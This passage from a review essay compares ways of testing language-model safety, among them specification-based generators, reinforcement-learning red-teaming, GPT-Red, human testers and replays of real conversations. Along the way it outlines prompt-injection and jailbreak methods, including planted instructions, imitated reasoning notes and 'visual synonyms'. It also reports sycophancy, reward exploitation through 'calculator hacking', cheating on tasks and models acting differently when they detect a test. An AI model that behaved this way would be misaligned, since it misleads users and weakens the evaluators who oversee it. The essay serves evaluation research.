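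To build the tests, Kong took 13 incidents from education in which someone had used an AI system. Given the title and description of each, a small Mistral model wrote five harmful prompts that the user might have typed. This gave 65 unsafe prompts, more than half of them about cheating. Kong then added 65 harmless prompts.

Kong sent the prompts to three versions of Llama Guard, a classifier that flags unsafe text. They caught only 48% to 51% of the unsafe ones, which resembles Gehrmann and colleagues' finding that general guardrails miss financial risks. We can learn little from Kong's result about how a chatbot would have replied, because Kong didn't test any. It is also debatable whether a filter should block every student who asks for exam answers.

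Each of these prompts is based on a real event, so nobody can dismiss the risk as far-fetched. The bank could write prompts from its complaints file in the same way. But an incident can become a test only after it has happened and someone has reported it. A customer who gets a worse rate than her neighbour may never find out, and so never complain.

### A developer's own claims

Developers publish statements about how their models behave, and a tester can check those statements one by one. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, did this with behaviour guidelines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 prompts for each of 118 statements, or 2,360 in all, and the researchers ran them on 16 models. With each company's own model as the judge, Anthropic's model followed its guidelines in about 82% of tests, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. (Google's guidelines were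 rules from 2022 for an earlier chatbot, Sparrow, so its low score is not too surprising.)

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) asked how many of a developer's safety claims an existing benchmark tests. Their method, LEST, starts from system cards, the documents that developers publish to describe a model's behaviour, risks and test results. A program extracted 178 candidate statements from the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, covering mental health and self-harm, harmful and violent content, and fairness. Three researchers voted on each statement and accepted 56 as safety claims.

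Only 29 of the 56 could be tested by sending prompts to the model. Most of the rest were about the model's inner workings or about an evaluation that outsiders can't repeat.

The researchers picked 97 test prompts in the same three areas from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. They counted a claim as covered if at least two of the three researchers agreed that some prompt tested it. By this standard, the benchmark covered 17 of the 29 claims.

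LEST looks for cases where a model refuses a harmful request and then complies with a reworded version. Such a case can count against only some claims. For example, a harmful reply would support the testable claim that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts. The researchers judged 11 claims suited to a refusal check.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety claims | 31 | 25 | 56 |
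| Testable by prompting | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Suited to a refusal check | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Suited and covered by the benchmark | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Contradicted by a confirmed failure | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Both models refused more than 95% of the 97 original prompts. A program then altered the prompts by swapping in synonyms, adding or deleting adjectives and adverbs, paraphrasing, changing "I" to "a person" or the reverse, or replacing one social group with another. These changes were supposed to leave the harmful request intact. The researchers sent 1,836 altered prompts to both models, and three classifiers voted on each reply. They flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original prompt and seemed to comply with the altered one.

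The researchers read the 312 cases and confirmed 19. In 159 of them, the alteration had removed the harmful intent, so the model had done nothing wrong by answering. Another 88 of the altered prompts clearly kept the intent, and the other 65 were unclear or the researchers disagreed about them. They then examined the replies to the 88 prompts and to 47 of the unclear ones. They decided that the model had not complied with the harmful request in 94 of these 135 cases.

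In a separate sample of 150 altered prompts, 89% kept their harmful intent, compared with 28% of the prompts behind the apparent failures. The gap arises because a model is much more likely to answer a prompt that has become harmless, so broken tests are overrepresented among the apparent failures. If the sample is typical, almost 400 of the 3,672 replies were to prompts without a clear harmful intent, more than enough to account for most of the 312 apparent failures. Repeating the tests would not have exposed the problem. When the researchers ran the 312 cases four more times, the classifiers again labelled about 80% of the replies as compliant.

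The 19 confirmed failures contradict six of the nine claims that were both covered and suited to the check, which is less serious than it sounds. Four of the six are about Claude and mental health, and the paper's breakdown by topic shows that a single reply contradicts all four, because one prompt can test several claims. One other reply contradicts a fifth. Claude had refused to list slurs against one ethnic group, but it listed slurs against another when the program altered the request. It did the same in four reruns, so the failure is real. But the claim comes from Anthropic's account of a question-answering test for bias, and Anthropic may not have meant it as a promise about every conversation. The three researchers agreed only moderately on which claims a refusal check can test.

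The coverage figures are the more useful result. SORRY-Bench supplied 62 prompts on harmful and violent content, and all 25 of the GPT-5.5 claims were about that subject. Yet two of the three claims suited to a refusal check had no prompt that tested them. A benchmark can cover the same subject as a claim without testing the claim. For example, the bank's 1,000 approve-or-refuse tests would not support a claim that its chatbot quotes everyone the same rate.

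Automated judges can badly overcount failures. In LEST, the classifiers flagged 16 times as many failures as people confirmed. The ratio won't be the same elsewhere, because many of LEST's false alarms came from faulty rewording. But the failure counts for ASTRAL and POLARIS also come from automated judges, so they deserve some suspicion. Judges can also miss failures. Moshood and colleagues read only the flagged cases, so there may be more than 19 real failures. IMDA advises testers to have human experts check a sample of the verdicts, and to treat automated judges as a supplement to human judgement.

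### Complete by its own list

The obvious objection is that tests can cover everything in a specification and still miss what it leaves out. ASTRAL fills all 420 of its cells, but no cell covers a second language or a long conversation. POLARIS reaches every clause of its policies, but Lu and colleagues accept that its tests can only be as good as those policies. The bank could fill a grid of races, incomes and loan types and still miss a gap like the one MortarBench found with its question about foreign deposits. IMDA makes a similar point about benchmarks in general, which it considers useful for anticipated risks but poorly suited to unanticipated ones.

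People who favour specifications can reply that a gap in a document is at least visible. Anyone who reads ASTRAL's three lists can see that language is missing, and Ugarte and colleagues point this out. Gaps in TroubleLLM's 7 billion parameters are much harder to find, although the 13 headings in its training data are a good clue.

A written specification also lets readers dispute its wording. Ahmed and colleagues tested an OpenAI statement on preventing imminent harm, which tells the model to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. Most models scored badly on it, and in one case the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the statement was at fault, which they could do only because OpenAI had published it and the judges had to apply it. A generator trained on the same bad rule would have produced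 the same bad tests, but readers would have had no written rule to examine.

For this to work, testers have to report their gaps honestly. Moshood and colleagues label a claim "not covered" if no prompt tests it, and "no counterexample observed" if the tests found nothing wrong. They never call a claim verified. The bank could follow the same rule and list each untested promise in its report.

Noticing what a specification leaves out also takes a reader who knows what to look for. The bank's lawyers would probably notice if it didn't mention interest rates. They are less likely to notice that it lacks a question about foreign deposits, unless one of them has had to explain to a lender why her uncle sends her money from Lagos.

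## The case for searching for failures instead of specifying them

A bank can't put a question about foreign deposits in its specification if nobody there has thought of foreign deposits. Some researchers therefore let the generator find its own prompts. They send each prompt to the model under test, have a judge score the reply, and reward the generator when the reply is bad. The tester only has to recognise a failure, which is usually easier than predicting what will cause one. (TroubleLLM also learned from replies, but not from those of the model under test.)

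### Half a million questions

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) makes an early and influential version of this case. It opens with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users got to send racist tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft admitted that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

Perez and colleagues looked for offensive replies from a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller classifier judged the replies. They compared four methods:

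1. Have Gopher continue a list of questions to ask someone. The instruction says nothing about causing offence.
2. Add five of the resulting questions to the list as examples, favouring those that drew offensive replies.
3. Train Gopher further on the questions that drew offensive replies.
4. Use reinforcement learning, in which the generator writes questions and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The reward rose with the classifier's confidence that the reply was offensive. A penalty discouraged the generator from drifting far from its starting point, and the researchers tried three strengths of it.

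They also counted how many of the three-word sequences in each set of questions were unique, as a rough measure of variety.

| Source of the questions | Replies judged offensive | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| List with examples | 7.7% | 66.8% |
| Further training on failures | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 33.3% |
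| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Paid human testers | 11.7% | 69.1% |

With the weak penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot often said something nasty when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, so the generator kept producing versions of that question. The attack success rate was 42.3%, but the bank would learn little from seeing the same weakness repeatedly.

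The plain list is the stronger evidence for searching. Its half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, although only about 2% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of the human testers' questions. Perez and colleagues identified the 100 phrases most likely to mark a reply as offensive, and 37 of those phrases never appeared in the human testers' data. We would expect some difference because the human testers had been testing other chatbots, but harmless small talk still revealed failures that people trying to be provocative hadn't recorded.

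### Why the reward narrows the search

Suppose three prompts get a bad reply 50%, 45% and 40% of the time. A generator that always writes the first earns an average reward of 0.50, while one that writes all three equally often earns 0.45. The tester would rather have all three, but the reward favours repeating the first.

The penalty works against this. In the usual form of the method, training maximises

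$$\mathbb{E}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for the reply $y$, $\pi$ is the generator, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible generator under this objective writes each prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to

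$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta},$$

where $R(x)$ is the average reward for that prompt. Take two prompts that were equally likely at the start, with rewards of 0.5 and 0.4. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the better prompt becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. If $\beta$ is 0.01, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

A strong penalty preserves variety by keeping the generator close to a model that wasn't much good at finding failures. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) tried several penalty strengths, and none gave both variety and success at finding failures. Making the generator choose its words more randomly didn't give enough variety either. They point out that the objective doesn't distinguish a new prompt from one the generator has already written hundreds of times.

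### Paying for novelty

Hong and colleagues added a reward for novelty. Stripped to two terms, the reward for a prompt is

$$F(x) + \lambda N(x),$$

where $F$ is the judge's estimate that the reply is a failure, $N$ says how different the prompt is from all earlier ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much novelty counts.

Here are three invented prompts for the bank's chatbot. Prompt A rewords a question that has already worked many times, about whether people from a certain district pay on time. Prompt B asks whether monthly transfers from an uncle abroad will hurt an application, and the chatbot sometimes responds with suspicion. Prompt C asks for the branch's opening hours as a sea shanty.

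| Prompt | $F$ | $N$ | Reward, $\lambda = 0$ | Reward, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Reward, $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1 | **0.90** | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.60 | **1.00** | 3.00 |
| C | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | **3.05** |

Without the novelty term, A scores highest. B overtakes it once $\lambda$ passes about 0.43, and C overtakes B once $\lambda$ passes 2.75. A represents attacks that repeat a known strategy, and C represents attacks that are novel but don't work. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes these as the two usual shortcomings of automated red-teaming. Hong and colleagues used the same weights in all their experiments but warn that the right weights may depend on the model or task.

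Hong and colleagues' full method has two novelty terms, one for shared sequences of words and one for similarity of meaning, plus a bonus for randomness. The novelty terms made the prompts more varied. Against two chatbots trained to follow instructions, the full method also found more failures than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The researchers suspect that good prompts were hard to find in that setting, so a generator that kept exploring had an advantage.

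Their most striking result concerns a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies. It had given no toxic replies on a standard set of test prompts, but a generator with only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier rated as toxic. The paper's main text shows four of these exchanges, and most of the replies are merely silly. In one, which the classifier rated 94% likely to be toxic, Llama 2 politely tells the user that a language model can't become a doctor. In another, it denies that college football is a real activity. Many of the 196 could be false alarms, so the number is poor evidence of how often Llama 2 was toxic.

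A new prompt also doesn't necessarily expose a new failure mode. The bank's generator could write a hundred questions, each on a different subject, that all exploit the chatbot's tendency to accept a false premise. These prompts could still score as very different from one another on the measures Hong and colleagues used.

### Choosing the goals first

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem at OpenAI. The generator could produce attacks on many subjects while still relying on a few tactics.

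They split the job in two. First, a general language model lists many goals, such as getting the model under test to explain one particular crime, and writes a yes-or-no test for each. It can also extract goals from old human attempts, including ones that no longer work, because at this stage the goals only have to be varied. Then reinforcement learning trains a generator to find prompts that achieve them. The reward comes from another model's answer to the test for that goal. (For unsafe replies, half of it comes from a general moderation filter.)

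To vary the tactics, Beutel and colleagues had the generator make several attempts in a row. They gave it its earlier attempts and a larger reward for a new one that both worked and differed from them. Their measure of difference focuses on style and tactics, so the generator can't get the larger reward just by changing the subject.

The bank could have a model list 200 ways in which a mortgage chatbot might wrong a customer, then search for prompts that cause each one. That list would still be a specification, though a loose one that the bank didn't write. It might include suspicion of foreign deposits, since a model trained on thousands of complaints about banks may list problems that the bank's lawyers didn't think of. If the list leaves out that suspicion, nothing in particular directs the generator to look for it.

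### Keeping the best prompt in each cell

Another way to preserve variety is to reserve a place for each kind of prompt. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid with ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. The grid resembles ASTRAL's, but a search keeps improving the prompts in it.

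In each round, the program takes a prompt from the grid and picks a different cell to aim for, favoring cells whose current prompt is weak. A general model, which needs no special training, rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell. The model under test answers the new prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The program keeps whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer. A prompt that works for one crime may need only a small change to work for another, so successes in one cell help fill the rest.

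After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the remaining prompts successful against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% against two others. The search had therefore found a prompt that worked in nearly every cell. These figures aren't estimates of how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the search discarded the prompts that did worse.

Even this search needed a filter to keep its prompts varied. Samvelyan and colleagues normally discard a rewritten prompt if it is too similar to the one it came from. When they removed this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, and a measure of repetition rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search had started to put nearly the same prompt in many cells, so a full grid can contain far fewer than 100 different attacks.

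### More failures or more kinds of failure

In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested the trade-off on a much larger scale. They describe each test by features of its content, its style and any deliberate errors, such as misspellings. A language model turns each combination of features into a prompt. The search then takes combinations that did well, swaps features between them, changes a few at random and tests the new combinations.

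Searching avoids running a complete grid of tests, which grows rapidly as features are added. Eight features with five values each give 390,625 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to run at five seconds per test.

The earlier system, STELLAR, rewarded only failures, and its search settled on the areas where failures were most common. The new version also rewards distance from an archive of earlier failures. From time to time, it replaces tests that found no failures with new combinations, chosen either at random or by drawing a batch and keeping the one farthest from the archive.

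The researchers ran more than a million tests on five systems, two of them industrial prototypes, using eight language models in 18 set-ups. The tests covered safety questions, in-car navigation and control of car functions such as windows and lights. In nearly all the set-ups, guided search found substantially more failures than random testing or working through combinations. When the search also rewarded variety, it found fewer failures but a broader range of failure types on all five systems. Keeping the farthest candidate gave the best balance between number and variety.

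This is good evidence that the narrowing Perez and colleagues saw in 2022 wasn't limited to one chatbot. It is also a reason for testers to look at how many kinds of failure they find, rather than how many failures. For example, a bank that wants to know what is wrong with its chatbot should prefer 50 failures of ten kinds to 500 failures of three kinds.

Search also does well against people when both get the same number of tries. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared methods on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their search, which had to keep its prompts varied, found 47 vulnerabilities, compared with 12 for human experts and 18 for templates. Since people need longer for each try, a comparison by cost would probably favour the search even more. The paper also reports full coverage,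 but this means the search found at least one problem in each of six categories chosen in advance.

### GPT-Red

The biggest search of this kind is OpenAI's GPT-Red. In *GPT-Red* (July 2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained GPT-5.5 to attack other models, using roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Most of the work concerns prompt injection. In its indirect form, someone plants instructions in an email, web page or file, and an AI agent that reads them obeys them instead of its user. For example, a mortgage applicant might hide an instruction in a payslip.

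GPT-Red learned by self-play, training at the same time as the models it attacks, called defenders. Each scenario comes with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can control and what counts as success. For example, GPT-Red might control a single search result and succeed if the defender leaks a file. It can try drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final attack. GPT-Red earns no reward if that attack breaks the scenario's rules. Otherwise, it earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

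In early experiments by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker trained against only one defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Self-play alone should prevent this, because an attack stops working once the defender learns to resist it, and they did see attacks succeed, fail as the defender adapted, and give way to others. To prevent the collapse, they trained the attacker against many defenders, especially ones that were good at resisting different kinds of attack, so that no single trick would work on all of them.

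They offer some evidence that this worked. In an early run against nine defenders, attacks that beat one didn't always beat the other eight, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each, though it could also mean that some of the attacks were fragile. The claim that the finished GPT-Red's attacks are diverse is based on reading them, not on counting how many kinds there are. However, three of the paper's benchmarks come from training runs in which the attacker had specialised, in one case in fake conversations meant to override the system's instructions.

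OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people at attacking GPT-5.1, using scenarios from a public prompt injection competition that were different from those in GPT-Red's training. According to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios and people did in 13%. This shows that GPT-Red is better at attacking GPT-5.1 when the scenario and goal are given, but the comparison didn't test who is better at thinking of scenarios. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red hasn't considered.

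GPT-Red can find new classes of attack too. An early version discovered that planted text could imitate the notes a model writes to itself while reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. OpenAI reports success rates of up to 95% or more for these attacks on GPT-5.1, and below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks. No one had to specify the trick in advance, which is what advocates of search hope for. Other researchers discovered it independently at about the same time, though, so people were able to find it without GPT-Red.

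### What the designers still decide

People set limits on all of these searches. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed their risks and styles beforehand, and Sorokin and colleagues' search can only combine the features it is given. GPT-Red has had less training on images, conversations with several turns, and attempts to get harmful content. Of these, the bank would care most about the conversations. People also choose GPT-Red's goals. When it attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, it achieved all three objectives people had given it, including cancelling another customer's order.

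The reward also limits the search, and a strong search will find loopholes in the reward. In GPT-Red's training on harmful content, Wallace and colleagues had to reject attacks that already contained the harmful material and only asked for a translation. In another exercise, the defender was told not to use emojis or symbols, and an attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. The attacker had found a fault in the test, and the paper describes such tricks as common.

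The judge matters more in a search than in a fixed set of tests. If a judge wrongly flags a certain kind of harmless reply, a fixed set will contain a few such cases, but a search will favour them because they score well. If the judge overlooks a kind of failure, finding it doesn't raise the score, so the search shifts to other kinds. Samvelyan and colleagues' results show how much the choice of judge can matter. For 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 harmful behaviours, one classifier counted 8 successes and another counted 66. In a separate test on cybersecurity, an automated judge rated every attack successful, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%, depending on the model.

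A reply that flags a foreign deposit may look reasonable on its own, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares replies across names. A judge that scores one reply at a time will never reward the generator for finding this unfairness, however long the search runs.

Perez and colleagues found a partial workaround. They had Gopher extend a list of 31 protected groups and write questions with a blank for the group, then compared how often the replies about each group were offensive. Some of the groups Gopher added were useless, such as gnomes and people who like brunch. But the comparison showed that the chatbot was often offensive about white men and other majority groups, which a tester who listed only minorities would have missed. The bank could do the same with names and questions about bank statements, but only if it had already decided to compare replies by name.

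## The case for human testers and real conversations

Some researchers look for unknown failures by studying how people use a chatbot. If a customer mentions money her uncle sends from abroad and somebody reads the chatbot's reply, the bank can find a failure involving foreign deposits that none of its staff thought to test for. Before release, the bank can ask people unlike its own staff to try the chatbot, or it can take conversations customers had with an earlier version and see how the new one would reply.

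### What outside testers notice

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI brings in people from outside the company to test its models. The company decides which risks to focus on, picks testers with suitable expertise, gives them instructions and access to the model, and turns some of their findings into repeatable tests.

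The best argument for human testers is what they have found. People talking to the voice version of GPT-4o noticed that it sometimes answered in an imitation of their voice, which few people would think to test for until they had heard it. Testers of the image generator DALL-E got around its ban on sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden ones.

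Ahmad and colleagues also list weaknesses of human testing. A finding can go out of date with the model's next update. The work costs money, strains testers, and can leave behind records of harmful methods that the company then has to protect. As models learn more, fewer people can tell whether an expert-sounding answer is dangerous. This problem is worse for chemistry than for mortgages, where an experienced adviser can still spot a bad answer.

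These examples show that people can find failures nobody had listed, but we can't tell from them how many failures people miss, or what a test generator would have found for the same money. GPT-Red easily beat people when both attacked the same scenarios, but people had supplied those scenarios.

### People who follow a grid

Human testers left to themselves tend to try the same few things. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried to prevent this in *STAR* by assigning each tester a combination of conditions. The instructions might specify which rule to get the model to break, what kind of task to disguise the attempt as, and which social group to target, sometimes defined by both race and gender. The tester then improvised a conversation that met these conditions.

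This is the same idea as ASTRAL's grid, with a person in place of GPT-3.5. Weidinger and colleagues report that it covered the risks they had set out better than looser instructions did, and showed in more detail where the model failed, at no extra cost. They also chose some of the judges from the group under attack. These judges were more likely than the others to say that a reply broke a rule against hate speech or stereotypes. When judges disagreed, another person weighed their reasons instead of just averaging the scores.

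A more sensitive judge isn't always more accurate, since a judge can flag too much. But when a reply puts a customer off applying, much of what the bank wants to know is how people like that customer react to it. *STAR* is good evidence that people can work to a specification without a script. It is weaker evidence that they can find unknown failures, because the researchers chose the conditions, and a tester assigned to race and hate speech has little reason to mention an uncle in Lagos.

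### What employers let testers look for

In practice, employers can give testers even less freedom. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it. One expert worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, writing prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. Another tester, at a social media company, was on a team of four who each monitored their own set of keywords, and said that their discussions never went beyond those keywords. A test generator that takes keywords could do much of this work.

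Timing also limits what testers can achieve. Most of the people interviewed joined after the software was built, some just before release, when a serious finding meant expensive changes. One recalled that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that they should let the defending team win.

Ren and colleagues also found that testers seldom drew on research with users, and gave vague answers when asked whom they were protecting. A therapy chatbot shows how neglecting such research can cause problems. The psychologists who advised on it knew the standard psychological questionnaires well, but didn't know how it felt to get one from a chatbot. Users were often confused or dissatisfied when the AI sent them these questionnaires, and the developers had to shorten them.

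A sample of seventeen people, partly recruited through one another, can't show how common any of this is. Still, the bank gains little from hiring human testers if it gives them the same list it would have given to a generator. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a related complaint, that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the application around it and its effects on society. The bank's testers would need to try the whole process of applying for a mortgage, including what happens after the chat.

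In the same interviews, eleven of the testers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. That is a reason not to replace people yet, though the interviews predate GPT-Red, so the complaints may be out of date.

### A failure that users liked

An OpenAI update from April 2025 shows both the value of human testers and the limits of watching users. The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), results from the company's prepared tests generally looked good. Results from its A/B test also looked good. In that test, a small number of real users tried the new version, and the company compared their ratings and habits with everyone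 else's.

Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and hadn't named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it. The users in the A/B test were real, but their ratings were a poor measure of sycophancy because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI suspects that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. A bank that asked customers to rate its chatbot could make the same mistake, since a customer may well give a high rating to a chatbot that tells him he can afford a bigger loan.

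### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published the largest test of the other approach in July 2026. They call it deployment simulation. Its aim is to predict how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use, and it works like this:

1. Take a real conversation with an older model and cut it off before one of the model's replies.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
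3. Check that reply for each kind of misbehaviour on a list.
4. Use the share of bad replies to predict the rate after release.

Suppose a customer tells the bank's current chatbot that she saved a deposit with help from family abroad, then asks which documents she needs. To test a new chatbot without inventing a customer, the bank would give it this real conversation up to and including her question. An auditor can then flag the reply if it asks her to prove that her family isn't laundering money.

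Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations, covering four model releases and 20 categories of misbehaviour. They then compared the predictions with what the models did after release.

In 92% of comparable cases, the method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Deliberately hard prompts did so in 54%, which is little better than chance. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses hard prompts to compare two versions of a chatbot. Such prompts are chosen because they cause trouble, so they overrepresent situations that most users never create. A new version can handle those situations better and still get worse at everyday questions.

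Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But the predictions were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. In one category, the method underestimated the rate by a factor of 21.

These results can all be true at once, as some invented figures show. Each is a number of bad replies per 100,000.

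| Misbehaviour | Old model | Predicted for the new model | Actual for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| B | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 12 |

In all three cases, the old model's rate is closer to the actual rate than the prediction is, even though the prediction gets all three directions right and its correlation with the actual rates is above 0.99. The correlation is high mainly because A is far more common than C, which was already clear from the old model's rates.

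So the bank could use the method to decide whether a new version is likely to be worse than the current one, and in what respect, which it couldn't do by assuming that nothing changes. It should be much more careful about planning with the predicted rates. If it expected 10 bad replies a month and the prediction was 21 times too low, it would get 210.

### Calculator hacking

The most interesting result for unknown failures concerns a habit of GPT-5.1 that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for information. A flaw in training had rewarded even superficial use of web tools. Hardly anyone would have put this in a specification, and a search for offensive or dangerous replies wouldn't have rewarded a generator for finding it, because the replies could look decent.

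Williams and colleagues judged that deployment simulation could have discovered calculator hacking before release. This is weaker evidence than finding a failure without knowing about it beforehand, since a known pattern is easier to recognise. But it shows that evidence of a failure can be present in replies to ordinary, non-adversarial requests.

A person or a model still has to recognise the problem. With real conversations, the tester doesn't have to specify the prompts, but the 20 categories still specify the possible verdicts. A million replies are too many for people to read, so automated judges have to assess most of them, with the errors that LEST revealed. To catch unfair treatment of foreign deposits, the judges would again have to compare replies across customers. The bank could do this with enough conversations, but customers with uncles in Lagos would differ from customers with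 uncles in Leeds in more than their names.

### Models that recognise a test

Supporters of real conversations also point to evaluation awareness. A model that recognises an invented prompt as a test may not act as it would with customers, so the result can mislead even when testers are checking for a well-known failure.

Models are quite good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. For a randomly chosen pair with one record of each kind, a model that was guessing would rate the test as more test-like half the time. The 12 models did so between 76% and 89% of the time, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best.

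Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted. Signs that models do this unprompted come from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which cheema (2026) reviews in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. As cheema complains, Anthropic didn't report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

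Models may behave better when they think someone is checking, and some evidence fits this. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, three open models were less often unsafe in runs where their reasoning mentioned a possible test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24% of those runs and 39% of the others. The more obviously dangerous tasks may also look more like tests, so this doesn't prove that suspicion made the model careful. In one run, the model guessed that it was in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

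Even a small experiment is more convincing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days on a single, rather obvious trap and calls it very tentative, but the difference between the two versions is still striking.

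In OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that encounter a warning, restriction or other obstacle during long tasks. Unexpectedly, all six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. In an experiment, stating only that it was a test made no significant difference, but stating the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and stating an incorrect one lowered it.

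This may help to explain peralice's result too. The added line announced a test and mentioned that it measured the agent's behaviour, which is a fair hint that cheating would count against it. On this reading, a model that infers that the bank is testing its arithmetic might ignore a privacy warning it would have respected with a real customer, while one that infers the real purpose might behave better than it would with a real customer. Artificial tests can therefore make a chatbot look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and the tester can't correct for the error without knowing which way it runs.

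Researchers still disagree about how much it matters that models can recognise tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The effect probably varies a lot between models and tasks, so an average from one study isn't a safe guide to another chatbot.

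The bank can at least check how often its chatbot says it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a check, which counted how often a model called Beam remarked that it was being tested, both in safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. In those tests, the model sometimes pointed out what the user was attempting, which may be a good habit. This check misses suspicions the model doesn't state, but it would still warn the bank if the chatbot said that half the invented mortgage customers seemed fake.

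### How real is a replay?

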